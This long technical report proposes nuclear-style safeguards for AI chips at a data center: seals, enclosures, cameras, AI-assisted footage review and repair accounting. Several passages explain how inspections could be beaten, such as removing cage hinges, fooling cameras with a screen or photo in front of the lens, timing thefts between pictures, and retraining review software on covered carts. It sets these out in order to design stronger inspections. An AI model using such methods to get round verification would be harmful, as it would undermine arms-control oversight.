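On the return visit, the inspectors should start with the enclosure, because seeing an undamaged seal first could make them less careful about everything else. They then trace the seal's loop along its whole length and compare the seal's signature with the record. With an electronic seal, they also compare its log with the operator's work orders. If the log shows that a door was open for 38 minutes on a Tuesday morning, they treat this as an anomaly unless the work orders show a repair that day that plausibly took 38 minutes.

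If the seal is single-use, the inspectors have to cut it to look inside. They should stay at the door until they have attached a new seal and linked its record to the old seal's. Otherwise the check leaves a gap in the continuity of knowledge.

At five minutes per door, checking all 348 seals would take a pair of inspectors 29 hours, or about four working days. Checking a random sample would save little time. A single cage holds more chips than the goal quantity, so a thief needs to open only one door. Inspectors would have to check 314 of the 348 doors to have a 90% chance of checking that one.

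### Why the hinge matters as much as the seal

Even a flawless seal on a cage door's latch can't show whether the chips are still inside if anyone in the aisle can remove the door's hinges. Someone could open the door at the hinge side, take out two racks' worth of chips and put the door back. Inspectors would later find the right signature and an undamaged loop, because nobody had opened the latch.

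An intact seal shows only that the parts it joins have stayed together, so it protects a cage only if someone would have to separate those parts to get in. The Sandia training slides say, "Containment is as important as the seal that closes it," and add that this complex issue still lacked sufficient attention.

For each cage, the designers should list every part that someone could remove to make an opening, including hinges, wall and roof panels, pipe collars, the fiber socket panel and floor tiles. They can then weld each part in place, put its fasteners inside the cage or run the seal's loop through it.

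The fiber of an EOSS can be more than a kilometre long, so a single loop could pass through both doors and every removable panel of a cage. The site would then need 174 electronic seals instead of 348. But the log would record only when someone opened the cage, and inspectors would have to work out which door or panel was opened from the work orders or the cameras.

A long fiber could also protect the mesh itself. Smartt and Gastelum include panels and containers with optical fibers in their list of enclosures that reveal damage. If a cage had a surface of 68 square metres, like MIRI's enclosure, a kilometre of fiber woven through it would leave gaps of about 7 centimetres between strands. Cutting a hole big enough to remove a whole tray would break the fiber, but a hole for a single accelerator might fit between two strands.

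### Matching seals to uses

The best seal for each door depends mostly on how often people open it. If each rack needed one job a month, technicians would open the cages 1,389 times a month. Replacing a single-use seal each time would take nearly 16,700 seals a year, about as many metal cap seals as the IAEA distributed worldwide each year around 2016. The seals would be cheap, but an inspector would have to attend about 46 openings a day.

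Electronic seals avoid most of this work, because the IAEA lets operators attach or detach them and inspectors compare the seals' logs with declared activities. At an assumed $3,000 each, 348 seals would cost about $1 million, a quarter of the price of one rack. Cankaya expects a verification system to be politically and commercially acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The seals would cost about 0.02% as much as the racks, which are worth $5.6 billion, so the number of inspectors is likely to matter more than the price of the seals.

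If technicians use a cage's two doors equally, they open each about once a week, which adds roughly 100 entries a year to the log of that door's seal. The IAEA's 1998 requirements specified storage for 1,000 events, enough for years even with some entries about the seal's own condition. An older electronic seal stored only ten, so its memory would have filled in about five weeks. Batteries would need more attention than memory, because with a two-year battery life, inspectors would have to service 174 seals a year unless the seals used external power. Up to 32 EOSS seals can share one connection, so two connections in each of the six halls would be enough to read them all.

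The log can't show what technicians did while a door was open. Someone could remove chips during a declared repair, and the log would still match the work order. Cages therefore also need cameras and item counts.

Passive seals are better for chips that nobody needs to touch. If the site retires 20,000 chips a year and keeps them in storage, it will fill 5,000 more trays each year. Crates of 25 trays would each hold 100 chips, just under the goal quantity, so a thief would have to open at least two to take that many. The 200 new crates a year would need 200 passive seals, and the storeroom door would also be sealed. The door could have both a COBRA and a metal cap seal, a combination IAEA inspectors typically use, so that a thief would have to defeat two different designs without being detected.

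| Seal | What reveals an opening | How inspectors check it | Possible use at the chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Damage to the wire or cap, or the wrong marks inside | In a laboratory, after removal | Second seal on a storeroom |
| FVPS | Damage, or a mismatch with the reference photos | On site, with a handheld reader | Crates of retired chips |
| COBRA | Damage, or a changed pattern of light | On site, by comparing photos | Storerooms and rarely used panels |
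| Electronic optical seal | A logged opening, or erased keys | On site or remotely | Cage doors |
| Laser mapping | A changed surface map | On site, with a scanner | Crates that the operator has welded shut |
| Adhesive seal | Damage or deformation that remains after removal | By eye | Racks during an inventory |

Laser mapping would be worth the trouble only if nobody expected to open the crates again. The IAEA uses it on the casks in Canada and has tested it at a storage facility in Romania. The agency uses adhesive seals only for short periods, of 24 hours or less. Inspectors could put them on racks they have counted while they count the rest of the hall.

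### Protecting the inspectors' own equipment

Inspectors also leave cameras, recorders and other equipment behind, and someone who could alter a recorder might not need to touch the seals on the cages. This equipment needs enclosures that show any attempt to open or penetrate them. The equipment is easier to protect than the cages because inspectors own its enclosures and can choose their design. The walls of some IAEA seals and cameras contain optical fibers, and a light sensor could reveal a break in a box that should always be dark. Other designs use ceramic or glass, which shatters and is hard to reassemble.

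The cables are a weak point when a sensor doesn't sign its own data. Sandia's slides describe running such cables through metal conduit, which inspectors then examine by eye, and conclude that a better method is needed. At the illustrative site, with cables to 348 doors, it would be much simpler to require every seal and camera to sign its data before sending it.

Sandia has also developed seals and enclosures that turn brown when damaged. Beads in the material contain a chemical that reacts with oxygen to make melanin, the pigment in hair and skin. The stain can appear within an hour and is very easy to see after a day. On an enclosure, it can show where the attack happened. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a camera in the room could probably reveal the change before the next visit. The technology is still a prototype, and Sandia's researchers stressed that the IAEA was not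 a customer.

### Heat, vibration, airflow and fire

Heat should not be a problem for electronic seals. The IAEA's 1998 requirements set an operating range of -35°C to 75°C. If air enters a rack at 25°C and warms by 15 degrees, a seal behind the rack would be at about 40°C. A seal touching a coolant return pipe could reach about 55°C. But batteries tend to age faster in heat, so the electronic unit should go on the cool side of the cage, with only the fiber running to the hot side.

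The inspectors' recorders are harder to cool because ventilation holes would weaken a tamper-indicating box. A closed metal box 40 centimetres on each side loses very roughly 80 watts of heat to still air when it is ten degrees warmer than its surroundings. That is enough to cool a small recorder but not a server that analyses video.

The seals need to be tested for vibration. The 1998 requirements, as Sandia lists them, set limits for temperature and humidity and call for protection against splashes, but give no limit for vibration. The fans and pumps in a data center run constantly, and a loose fiber connector could cause false records of openings. If each of the 348 seals recorded just one false opening a year, inspectors would have to investigate nearly one a day. The IAEA reports an encouraging overall availability of more than 99.9% for its cameras, electronic seals and other systems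 in the year to mid-2025, or fewer than one failure per thousand uses. But those systems were at nuclear facilities, so it would be sensible to try the seals on a few working cages before the site buys several hundred.

The seals would hardly affect airflow. A fiber cable 3 millimetres thick, woven across a grille with a strand every 7 centimetres, would cover about 4% of the grille, and the cooling design could allow for that.

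Fire safety imposes stricter limits. A technician who entered through the front door may have to escape through the rear door while it is still sealed. The rear door needs a push bar on the inside and a seal with a link that breaks under light pressure, but not so easily that a passing cart breaks it. The fire service should approve the design before inspectors attach any seals, and its crews must be free to cut through a cage without waiting for permission. An electronic seal would record when such an opening occurred, and inspectors would then have to recheck the chips.

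### What happened when specialists attacked seals

The best-known tests of seals come from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, which began at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and later moved to Argonne, another US government laboratory. The team tried to get past seals undetected so that users would know which ones were vulnerable. Johnston and Garcia report in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that the team learned how to defeat all 94 of the passive and electronic seals it studied. Most of these seals were in widespread use, including for critical applications.

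The 94 seal designs in the sample ranged from cheap adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997), the researchers made 132 successful entries, so at least some of the seals had more than one weakness. If the sample had been drawn at random from all seal designs, the result would imply with 95% confidence that skilled people can defeat at least 97% of designs. The sample was not random, but an inspectorate would be unwise to assume that skilled people could not defeat its own seal.

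*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) followed with a more thorough assessment of 198 additional seals. A later Argonne National Laboratory page, *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, puts the number the team had studied in detail at 244. That is less than the sum of 94 and 198, so the published counts must overlap or follow different rules. The team also knew from experience how people use seals. By 2005 it had spent 13 years on the subject and had examined hundreds of seals and cargo security programs (Johnston, 2005, *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*).

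These tests show what specialists can do to a seal. They don't measure how likely an operator is to succeed with one chance at a cage door, with cameras running and technicians nearby. They also predate the FVPS and the IAEA's newest electronic seal. However, the operator here could be a government with its own laboratories and plenty of time to practise on copies, and it would probably be at least as capable as Johnston's team.

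Johnston concluded that people should choose and use seals more carefully. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, Johnston (2006) argues that there is no best seal and no undefeatable one, and that the right choice depends on the adversary, the hasps and doors, and the personnel and their training, among other things. He also warns that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat, so a chip inspectorate should not rely on a supplier's claims about its own product. The IAEA has an independent body assess every sealing system it authorizes.

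For nuclear sites, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, recommend reducing the insider threat, having testers think like an adversary, and improving seals. They also stress that domestic and international safeguards are very different. A company that seals its own storeroom is worried about thieves, and it controls the building, the guards and the keys. An international inspectorate has to assume that the people who control these might be the adversary, so a good record in commercial data centers would not be enough to qualify a seal for an AI agreement.

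The team also designed four devices that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006), avoid the fundamental vulnerabilities of conventional seals. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, whereas an anti-evidence seal holds secret information from the start and destroys it when someone opens the seal. An intruder would have to restore information they never knew, which is harder than hiding damage. The EOSS similarly erases its keys, but only in response to an attack on its housing.

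### How inspectors can raise the risk for a cheat

Defenders of seals can reply that an operator has to defeat the inspection as well as the seal. An operator can practise on copies of a seal but can't know exactly what inspectors will compare if only the inspectorate has the reference photos. Inspectors can also vary which seals they remove for laboratory examination, and put seals of two different designs on the same door.

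Training helps inspectors detect tampering, and an inspectorate can measure by how much. Outside specialists could open some practice seals, hide the traces as well as they can, and mix the opened seals with untouched ones. If inspectors find 45 of 60 opened seals, the estimated detection probability is 75%, with a 95% confidence range of about 64% to 86%. The test should also count false alarms, because inspectors who called every seal suspicious would detect 100% of the opened ones.

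A 25% chance of detection deters a covert adversary that would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating, and a score of 75% would be far above that. But the score applies only to methods the specialists know. If there is a 30% chance that the operator has a new method that always works, the overall detection probability drops to about 53%. An inspectorate needs checks that don't depend on seals, because training people to recognize older methods can't lower the 30%.

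### How far to rely on seals

Baker was fairly confident that nuclear verification methods could be adapted to AI chips, provided that governments prepared well in advance. Cankaya, in the 2026 working paper for MIRI, is more pessimistic about seals. He considers seals, cameras and physically unclonable functions a "helpful layer of defense" but doubts that full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary will be possible soon, if ever. His design therefore requires cameras, sensors or even vetted guards from diverse backgrounds to monitor the site, so that seals and secret keys in the hardware are not the only defense.

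Baker and Cankaya disagree less than it first appears. Baker's confidence rests on several layers of checks and never depended on an unbeatable seal. Cankaya also accepts seals as one layer and would have inspectors randomly check any that are present. His proposal differs from nuclear practice mainly in that a person or device would always be watching, whereas nuclear inspectors often use seals so that they can leave.

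Their different levels of confidence also reflect what they want to protect. Baker was mainly concerned with whether chips had left declared control or had been altered. If an operator defeats a cage seal and takes 103 chips, a later count can still reveal the empty slots or dummies. Cankaya wants to protect devices that record what the chips are computing. If an operator alters one of those devices undetected, all its later records may be false, and counting the chips again won't reveal this. A change to the electronics is also much harder to spot than a missing tray.

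Baker's approach seems adequate for stored, unpowered chips. Inspectors could rely on passive seals between visits, as long as they regularly opened some crates at random and tested the contents. The cages of running chips at the illustrative site need closer supervision, because technicians open them dozens of times a day. The site already needs people at its loading bay and staff exit, so it could also have guards patrol the halls. If an agreement adds devices to monitor workloads, Cankaya's stricter rule should apply to those devices from the day they are installed.

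## Placing cameras and reviewing what they record

Electronic seals record when a cage door was open, and cameras can show part of what technicians did inside. According to the IAEA, cameras work best in storage areas such as spent fuel ponds, where few ordinary activities could be mistaken for a removal. A hall of AI racks is harder to monitor because, if technicians at the illustrative site do 46 jobs a day, a theft can look like another repair.

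### From the lens to the archive

The IAEA's standard equipment is the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS). Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, expected it to replace more than 1,200 older cameras within four or five years. The NGSS takes still pictures instead of film because stills use less battery power and are easier to process (Fournier 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*).

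Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes how the system handles an image. The camera has a 5-megapixel sensor and can take one picture a second. It signs each picture with its own private key, encrypts the result and saves it on an internal memory card. An interface unit in a tamper-indicating cabinet copies the picture, and a storage unit then copies it from there to two mirrored drives, making four copies in all. If the state allows remote monitoring, the system also sends the picture to the inspectorate. The camera regularly reports its own condition, so inspectors can learn of a fault before their next visit.

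The sensor, the critical electronics and the keys are in a sealed core inside the camera. The core destroys the keys if someone breaks into it, and the camera can then no longer sign anything. People other than inspectors can therefore replace parts outside the core without casting doubt on the recordings. At an AI site, the operator's own technicians could change a failed power supply.

| Protection | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
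|---|---|---|
| Sealed core that destroys its keys | Someone altering the electronics or copying the keys | Someone covering or turning the camera |
| Battery backup | A power cut, accidental or deliberate | Darkness, if the room lights fail too |
| Signature | Someone changing or replacing a picture after the camera took it | A false scene in front of the lens |
| Encryption | Outsiders viewing the pictures | Leaks by people who hold the decryption key |
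| Several copies | A failed or stolen drive | Loss of all the equipment at once |
| Remote transmission | Destruction of the recordings on site | Someone cutting the connection |

Data halls would often be too dark for cameras, because operators tend to switch off the lights when nobody is working there. The IAEA warns that a loss of light makes surveillance inconclusive, and developed a battery-powered LED lamp as a backup. Inspectors at an AI site could require permanent lighting, or infrared lamps if the cameras respond to infrared.

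Trusting the signatures requires trusting whoever certifies the keys. In the NGSS, the inspectorate issues the certificates that link each key to a camera, so anyone who controlled the inspectorate could certify a fake camera. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country could certify every camera separately, and inspectors would accept a picture only if both certificates were valid. According to Hadfi, the NGSS already has procedures that let several inspectorates and states share its data securely and review it independently.

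Researchers disagree about whether ordinary security cameras would be good enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that existing perimeter fences and cameras would probably be sufficient if both sides could monitor them. Inside the data center, it suggests, inspectors would more likely install their own cameras and aim them at the chips. The IAEA repeatedly looked for suitable commercial cameras, but by 2011 it had found none it could use without costly changes.

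Commercial cameras have improved since then. ONVIF, an industry group that sets standards for security equipment, now has a specification for signing video, and Sims reports that ONVIF has released open-source code to sign and check it. This would help with perimeter cameras, but a signature is of little use if the operator can open the camera and copy the key. The cameras near the chips should therefore still have a core that destroys its keys if someone tampers with it.

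### An authentic image can show a false scene

A valid signature shows that a particular camera produced a picture and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the camera had a clear view of the room. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that signing starts at the camera and so cannot reveal "before the lens" tampering. Someone could fix a photograph of a quiet aisle in front of the lens, and the camera would still produce pictures with valid signatures.

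One remedy is to put each camera in another camera's field of view, so that an intruder has to deceive both. A clock on the wall would help much less, because its owner can set it to any time.

Baldwin and colleagues at Sandia propose shining spots of light into the scene. The inspectorate's equipment would vary their color, brightness and position unpredictably, and software would check that the expected spots appear in the pictures. They built a laboratory mock-up with a safeguards camera and LEDs of four wavelengths. People could see a blue spot on a toolbox even in a brightly lit room, but the team had not yet automated the search for spots in the pictures. They developed the method for cameras that view a scene through a long optical tube, but say it would work equally well with ordinary ones.

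A well-equipped state might get around the spots by putting a screen in front of the lens and showing live video of the room with the thief edited out. The spots would still appear on the screen. This attack would have been very difficult in 2014 and is probably easier now. Measuring distance would be a useful second check, because it could reveal that the camera was facing a screen 20 centimetres away instead of a rack several metres away. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to add this check to its older cameras.

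### How often to take a picture

The IAEA wants at least two pictures of any item that someone moves, so that inspectors can tell which way it went. It therefore sets the interval well below the fastest removal time. If an item is in view for a time $D$ while it moves, and inspectors want at least $k$ pictures of it, the interval $T$ between pictures must satisfy

$$T \le \frac{D}{k}$$

If swapping a compute tray takes at least ten minutes, an image every two minutes would give inspectors about five chances to see the swap. One camera would take 720 images a day, and a hundred cameras would take 72,000. At ten images a second, an inspector would need two hours to review one day's images from all hundred cameras.

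The ten minutes should be the fastest time that anyone can achieve, because a thief who doesn't mind crashing the rack can skip most of the service procedure that a careful technician follows. Before choosing the interval, the inspectorate should time skilled technicians removing trays as quickly as they can. The times in the next table are all assumptions.

| Event | Time in view | Longest interval that gives two images | Images per camera per day |
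|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tray swap | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 |
| Hurried tray swap | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 1,440 |
| Cart crossing the view | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 8,640 |
| Person walking through a door | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 43,200 |

Fournier gives the IAEA's usual interval between pictures as one second to ten minutes or more. The agency takes pictures more often in enrichment plants than in storage facilities, where moving material may require a crane and take a long time. Chips are much easier to move than casks, so an interval that suits a cask storage facility could miss someone carrying a tray of chips out of a cage.

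If the thief leaves an empty slot, every later picture will show the gap, so the interval between pictures matters much more when the thief fills the slot with a dummy. The pictures before and after the swap then look the same. With an image every two minutes, a hurried one-minute swap would have only a 50% chance of appearing in a picture.

Those odds hold only if the thief doesn't know when the camera takes pictures. If the interval were fixed, someone who learned the timing, for example from bursts of network traffic, could work between two pictures. It would be better to divide the day into two-minute slots and have the camera take one picture at a random moment in each. A ten-minute swap would still appear in at least four pictures, but a thief couldn't predict when the camera would take the next one.

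Taking a picture every second everywhere would solve most of these problems but produce a huge number of images. If each image takes up about one megabyte, four cameras sharing one of the 128-gigabyte storage units Sandia describes would fill it in nine hours. At one image every two minutes, they would fill it in 44 days. Larger drives are cheap today, so the time needed to review the images is the more serious limit.

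### Why pictures cannot identify a chip

A camera can show a technician pulling out a tray, but all the compute trays at the illustrative site look alike, and the accelerators are hidden inside them.

A camera that covers a whole cage can't resolve the labels on the tray fronts. A 5-megapixel image is about 2,600 pixels wide, and the front of an eight-rack cage is about five metres wide, so each pixel covers about 2 millimetres. A digit 3 millimetres high would be one or two pixels tall, but legible text needs roughly ten. A camera above a repair bench could cover an area one metre wide, at 0.4 millimetres per pixel. A digit 4 millimetres high would be just about legible there if the technician held the label up to the camera.

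Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty and can resolve it with radiation detectors. Fournier describes how they compare pictures with the detectors' readings, so that the pictures show what caused a reading to change. Chips produce no such reading, so the closest substitute would be the rack's electronic records, which can show when a device key stopped responding. If a key stops responding at 10:14 and the picture from 10:14 shows a technician pulling out a tray, each record supports the other.

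Cameras can extend an identity check from one place to another. If a technician scans a tray at the rack and it stays in the cameras' view all the way to the repair room, the tray that arrives is the one the technician scanned. At one picture a second, a cart at walking speed moves about 1.4 metres between pictures, a short enough distance to follow a single cart. If two carts with identical trays pass behind a pillar, inspectors can no longer tell which is which and have to scan both trays again.

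### Where to put the cameras

The following layout for the illustrative site is only a worked example and assumes 29 cages in each of the six halls, with the fronts of neighbouring rows facing each other across an aisle.

| Place | Cameras | What the pictures should show |
|---|---|---|
| Front service aisles, one camera per two facing cages | 90 | Front doors, and tray fronts through the mesh |
| Rear service aisles, one camera per four cages | 48 | Rear doors, and work on pipes and cables |
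| Hall doors | 24 | People and carts passing between halls |
| Repair benches | 4 | Open trays, labels and loose boards |
| Spares store and store for retired chips | 4 | Every shelf, from two directions |
| Loading bay, staff exit and emergency exits | 12 | Everything that leaves or enters |

This makes 182 cameras, about 13% of the number the IAEA maintains worldwide. One camera can cover two facing cages because the NGSS accepts a fisheye lens with a view of more than 180 degrees and can record up to four fields of view at once. The stores follow the IAEA's typical arrangement of two or more cameras that together cover the whole area. A second camera also keeps recording if the first fails or someone knocks it out of position.

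The repair benches need the closest view because technicians there have a good reason to open a tray and remove a board. A board with two accelerators is small enough to hide under a jacket. The cameras have to show the technician's hands, and the benches should have no drawers or deep shelves. A camera this close may also record things the operator wants to keep secret, so the parties may have to agree to mask part of the picture.

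Cameras have blind spots that are hard to notice on a floor plan. A technician's back can hide a tray, a pulled-out tray can hide the ones below it from a camera above the aisle, and the service lift may block the view of a whole rack. Steel mesh is easy to see through from straight ahead but looks almost solid from a steep angle, so a camera at the end of a long aisle would show little of what happens inside the cages.

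Inspectors can find most blind spots with a dummy tray. One person carries it along every route from a cage to an exit, holding it low, behind a cart or under a coat, while another notes where it disappears from the pictures. They should repeat the test whenever the operator moves equipment. Each blind spot needs another camera, a mirror or a rule, such as keeping lifts out of a marked area when nobody is using them.

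### Letting doors and sensors trigger the camera

Triggers let a camera take one picture every two minutes while nothing happens and one a second when something does. The NGSS accepts trigger signals from electronic seals and other sensors. If a technician opened a cage, its seal would signal the nearest camera to take pictures faster until the door closed.

In the stores, weight sensors on the shelves could serve the same purpose, since they would register the removal of a 29-kilogram tray at once. Motion sensors would be useful in the stores and in halls at night, but less so in an aisle where technicians work all day. The IAEA was also evaluating a sensor that detects someone breaking through a wall and triggers a camera, which would suit the back panels of the cages.

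Suppose each of the 46 daily jobs keeps a cage open for an hour, and each of the 44 cameras outside the service aisles records an hour of movement a day. Including the regular pictures taken every two minutes, the site would produce about 455,000 images a day. If all 182 cameras took a picture every second around the clock, the total would be 15.7 million. At ten images a second, an inspector would need 12.6 hours to view a day's images in the first case and 437 hours in the second.

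A camera that records only when triggered will miss whatever the trigger misses. If the trigger is a seal, a thief who defeats the seal without opening its loop would also avoid being photographed. The camera must therefore keep taking pictures at regular intervals, whatever the sensors detect. Where nuclear material is difficult to access, the IAEA often covers a diversion path with two devices that don't share a way of failing, such as a seal and a camera. If the camera depends on the seal, a single failure can defeat both.

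The signals also need protection, because someone who can cut or imitate them could keep a camera recording at its slow rate during a theft, or set off thousands of false alarms until inspectors stop checking them closely. In 2014 Hadfi listed a way to authenticate external sensors among the features still in development. At the illustrative site, the sensors should sign their messages as the seals do, and report regularly so that a missing report counts as a fault.

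### How software reviews nuclear footage

The simplest review software compares successive pictures and marks those in which enough pixels have changed. This works well in a quiet storage room, but in a busy hall it would mark every passing technician.

For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed footage with a program called GARS. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) presents its replacement, which synchronizes footage from several cameras so that a reviewer can follow an object from one view to the next. The new program also detects motion better. IAEA inspectors who tested it expected it to shorten reviews significantly.

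The IAEA has since worked on software that recognizes objects. Its main test case is the spent fuel cask at plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, because it takes inspectors a great deal of time to review footage of casks on their way to dry storage. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) worked with two American laboratories to train a neural network to find casks in surveillance pictures (*Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*). The network reached a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 test images.

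*Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, which gives the same score, defines the measure as the area under the curve that relates precision to recall. Precision is the share of the software's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Making the software more sensitive usually raises recall and lowers precision. The score combines results across these settings, so it does not mean that the network missed 7.1% of the casks. An inspectorate would need the recall at the setting it plans to use.

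The researchers trained the network on roughly 1,900 images, and smaller training sets gave nearly as good results. They tested it on 475 randomly selected images, a fifth of the combined total, which suggests that they split a single collection. If so, many test images may have come from the same cameras as the training images, perhaps only minutes apart. The score would then be a poor guide to how well the network works at other plants.

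By 2024, the IAEA was testing software that detects cask movements, not just casks. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) call its accuracy "far superior" to that of the usual motion detection, though their summary gives no figures. The software processes remotely transmitted pictures, flags events in the review program and drafts a report for an inspector to check.

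The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, developed a tool for Euratom's inspectors, who check civil nuclear material in the EU. According to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the number of events that need close manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. Euratom is introducing it at installations across the EU.

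The 98% reduction measures how much work the tool saves, not how accurate it is. The reduction would still have been 98% if the tool had missed a twelfth important event. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still finds "everything that matters" but does not give a miss rate. Even if all 11 events mattered and the tool missed none, a sample that small would show only that the tool misses fewer than about 24% of such events, with 95% confidence.

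*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest. A general vision model, already trained on other pictures, converts each image into a set of features, and a small classifier learns to use these features to sort images into "relevant" and "not relevant". The software chooses which images an inspector should label and applies each label to similar images, so the inspector doesn't have to label thousands by hand. An earlier paper, *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues), says that inspectorates can't hire outsiders for the labelling because the footage is sensitive.

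A newer approach lets inspectors search pictures by describing what they want to find. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of such a tool during a training exercise. The tool processed the pictures overnight, and the team showed the results on the last day. The participants liked it, but the demonstration did not measure its accuracy.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, concludes that AI already makes reviewing footage more efficient but cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. It also suggests using AI to detect when surveillance equipment is starting to fail. This would be useful at a site with 182 cameras, where a lens can slowly drift out of focus without anyone noticing.

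### What to test before using the software in data centers

None of these results show how well software would detect the theft of an AI chip. A cask is large, distinctive, slow to move and rarely moved, whereas a tray is small and looks like 25,001 others. Technicians also move trays every day, so even software that recognized trays perfectly would still have to distinguish a theft from a repair.

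Training pictures should at least be easier to obtain for trays than for nuclear safeguards. Sandia researchers generated images of uranium containers by computer for *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* because publicly available pictures of safeguards-relevant objects are rare. An inspectorate could build one practice cage, fill it with scrapped hardware and film people working in it for a few weeks.

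The most important test is a large number of staged thefts. Actors would remove whole trays, single boards and single accelerators, both in the open and hidden among tools. If the software detects all $n$ of them, inspectors can be 95% confident that its miss rate for thefts of that kind is below

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the software misses fewer than 1% of thefts takes about 300 staged thefts with no misses. The test should use different cages and cameras from those used for the training pictures. Otherwise the software may score well by recognizing familiar backgrounds.

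The rate of false alarms needs a limit as well. Technicians would open the cages nearly 16,700 times a year, so software that wrongly flagged 2% of these openings would produce 333 false alarms a year, or almost one a day. A small team could check that many. At 20%, the team would have nine a day to check and might start dismissing alarms without looking.

Outside specialists should try to deceive the software as well as attack the seals. They could wear patterned clothing, change the lighting or carry a tray in an ordinary box. They should know how the software works, because a state probably would.

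Once the software is in use, inspectors should keep reviewing a random sample of the openings it did not flag. This review would show whether the software is getting worse at recognizing ordinary events, but it would rarely catch a theft. If inspectors reviewed 300 of the roughly 4,200 openings in a quarter, they would have only a 7% chance of reviewing the one in which a theft occurred.

Retraining the software on recent footage carries its own risk, because the operator controls what happens in front of the cameras. Technicians could start covering their carts with sheets, supposedly to keep off dust. After a few months of harmless covered carts, the software might treat them as normal and miss one carrying stolen trays. Inspectors should repeat the full set of staged thefts after each retraining and whenever the operator installs a new generation of racks.

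## Repairing, replacing and removing chips without losing track

When a tray fails, a technician has a legitimate reason to carry four chips out of a sealed cage. Assuming one job per rack per month was enough to compare the possible boundaries, but published failure records allow a better estimate for jobs that move accelerators, which matter most to inspectors.

### How often accelerators fail

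The usual baseline is Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 148 of them to faulty accelerators and 72 to faults in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory. (The paper gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, which would fit 126, but its counts add up to 419 only with 148.) Scaled to the illustrative site, the two causes give

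$$\frac{148+72}{16{,}384}\times\frac{365}{54}\times 100{,}008\approx 9{,}100$$

events a year, or 25 a day and 6.5 per rack per year. This is an upper case, because it assumes that every event makes a technician open the rack. Meta was counting stopped training jobs, not replaced parts, and its staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. Software handled the other interruptions.

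Restarting the job on the same hardware often resolves a failure. *Leto* (2026), a paper on this kind of recovery, cites figures showing that restarting resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 accelerators. If those shares applied to the 9,100 events, between 2,450 and 7,000 would remain, and some of these would need only a reset.

Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators. Faulty computation and high-bandwidth memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions listed. Assuming eight accelerators per server, these two causes would produce about 3,200 events a year at the illustrative site. But the paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 accelerators.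 That is 80 a day from all causes, nearly three times what the smaller job's rate would predict.

Little failure data is available for Blackwell chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of them in eight-chip servers, where operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of these failures came with an error code from the accelerator, and the prescribed response to each code is a restart, a reset or a reboot. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 13,200 such events a year, though with only ten events recorded, the true rate could easily be half that or almost double.

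Counts of parts actually replaced are even rarer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia accelerator from 2017. Of its 58 incidents, 8 required a new part, and only one of those parts was an accelerator. At that rate, the illustrative site would replace about 780 accelerators a year, but a single replacement is consistent with anything from 20 to 4,400.

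Hardware can also fail much sooner than expected. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's 18,688 accelerators lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

| Source | What was counted | Scaled to 100,008 chips, per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions from faulty H100s and their memory | 9,100 |
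| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from the same two causes in a later job | 3,200 |
| Lablup | Blackwell failures with an error code | 13,200 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | V100s replaced | 780 |
| *GATE* | Failures on Titan, at its rounded rate of 0.3 a year | 30,000 |

Nobody seems to have published a replacement rate for racks like those at the illustrative site. The calculations below therefore use the upper case of 25 tray swaps a day and a middle case of seven a day, or 2,450 a year. An inspectorate could estimate the actual rate from 90 days of work orders. At seven swaps a day, these would cover about 600 swaps, enough to estimate the rate to within about 8% if failures were independent.

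### What the repairs add up to

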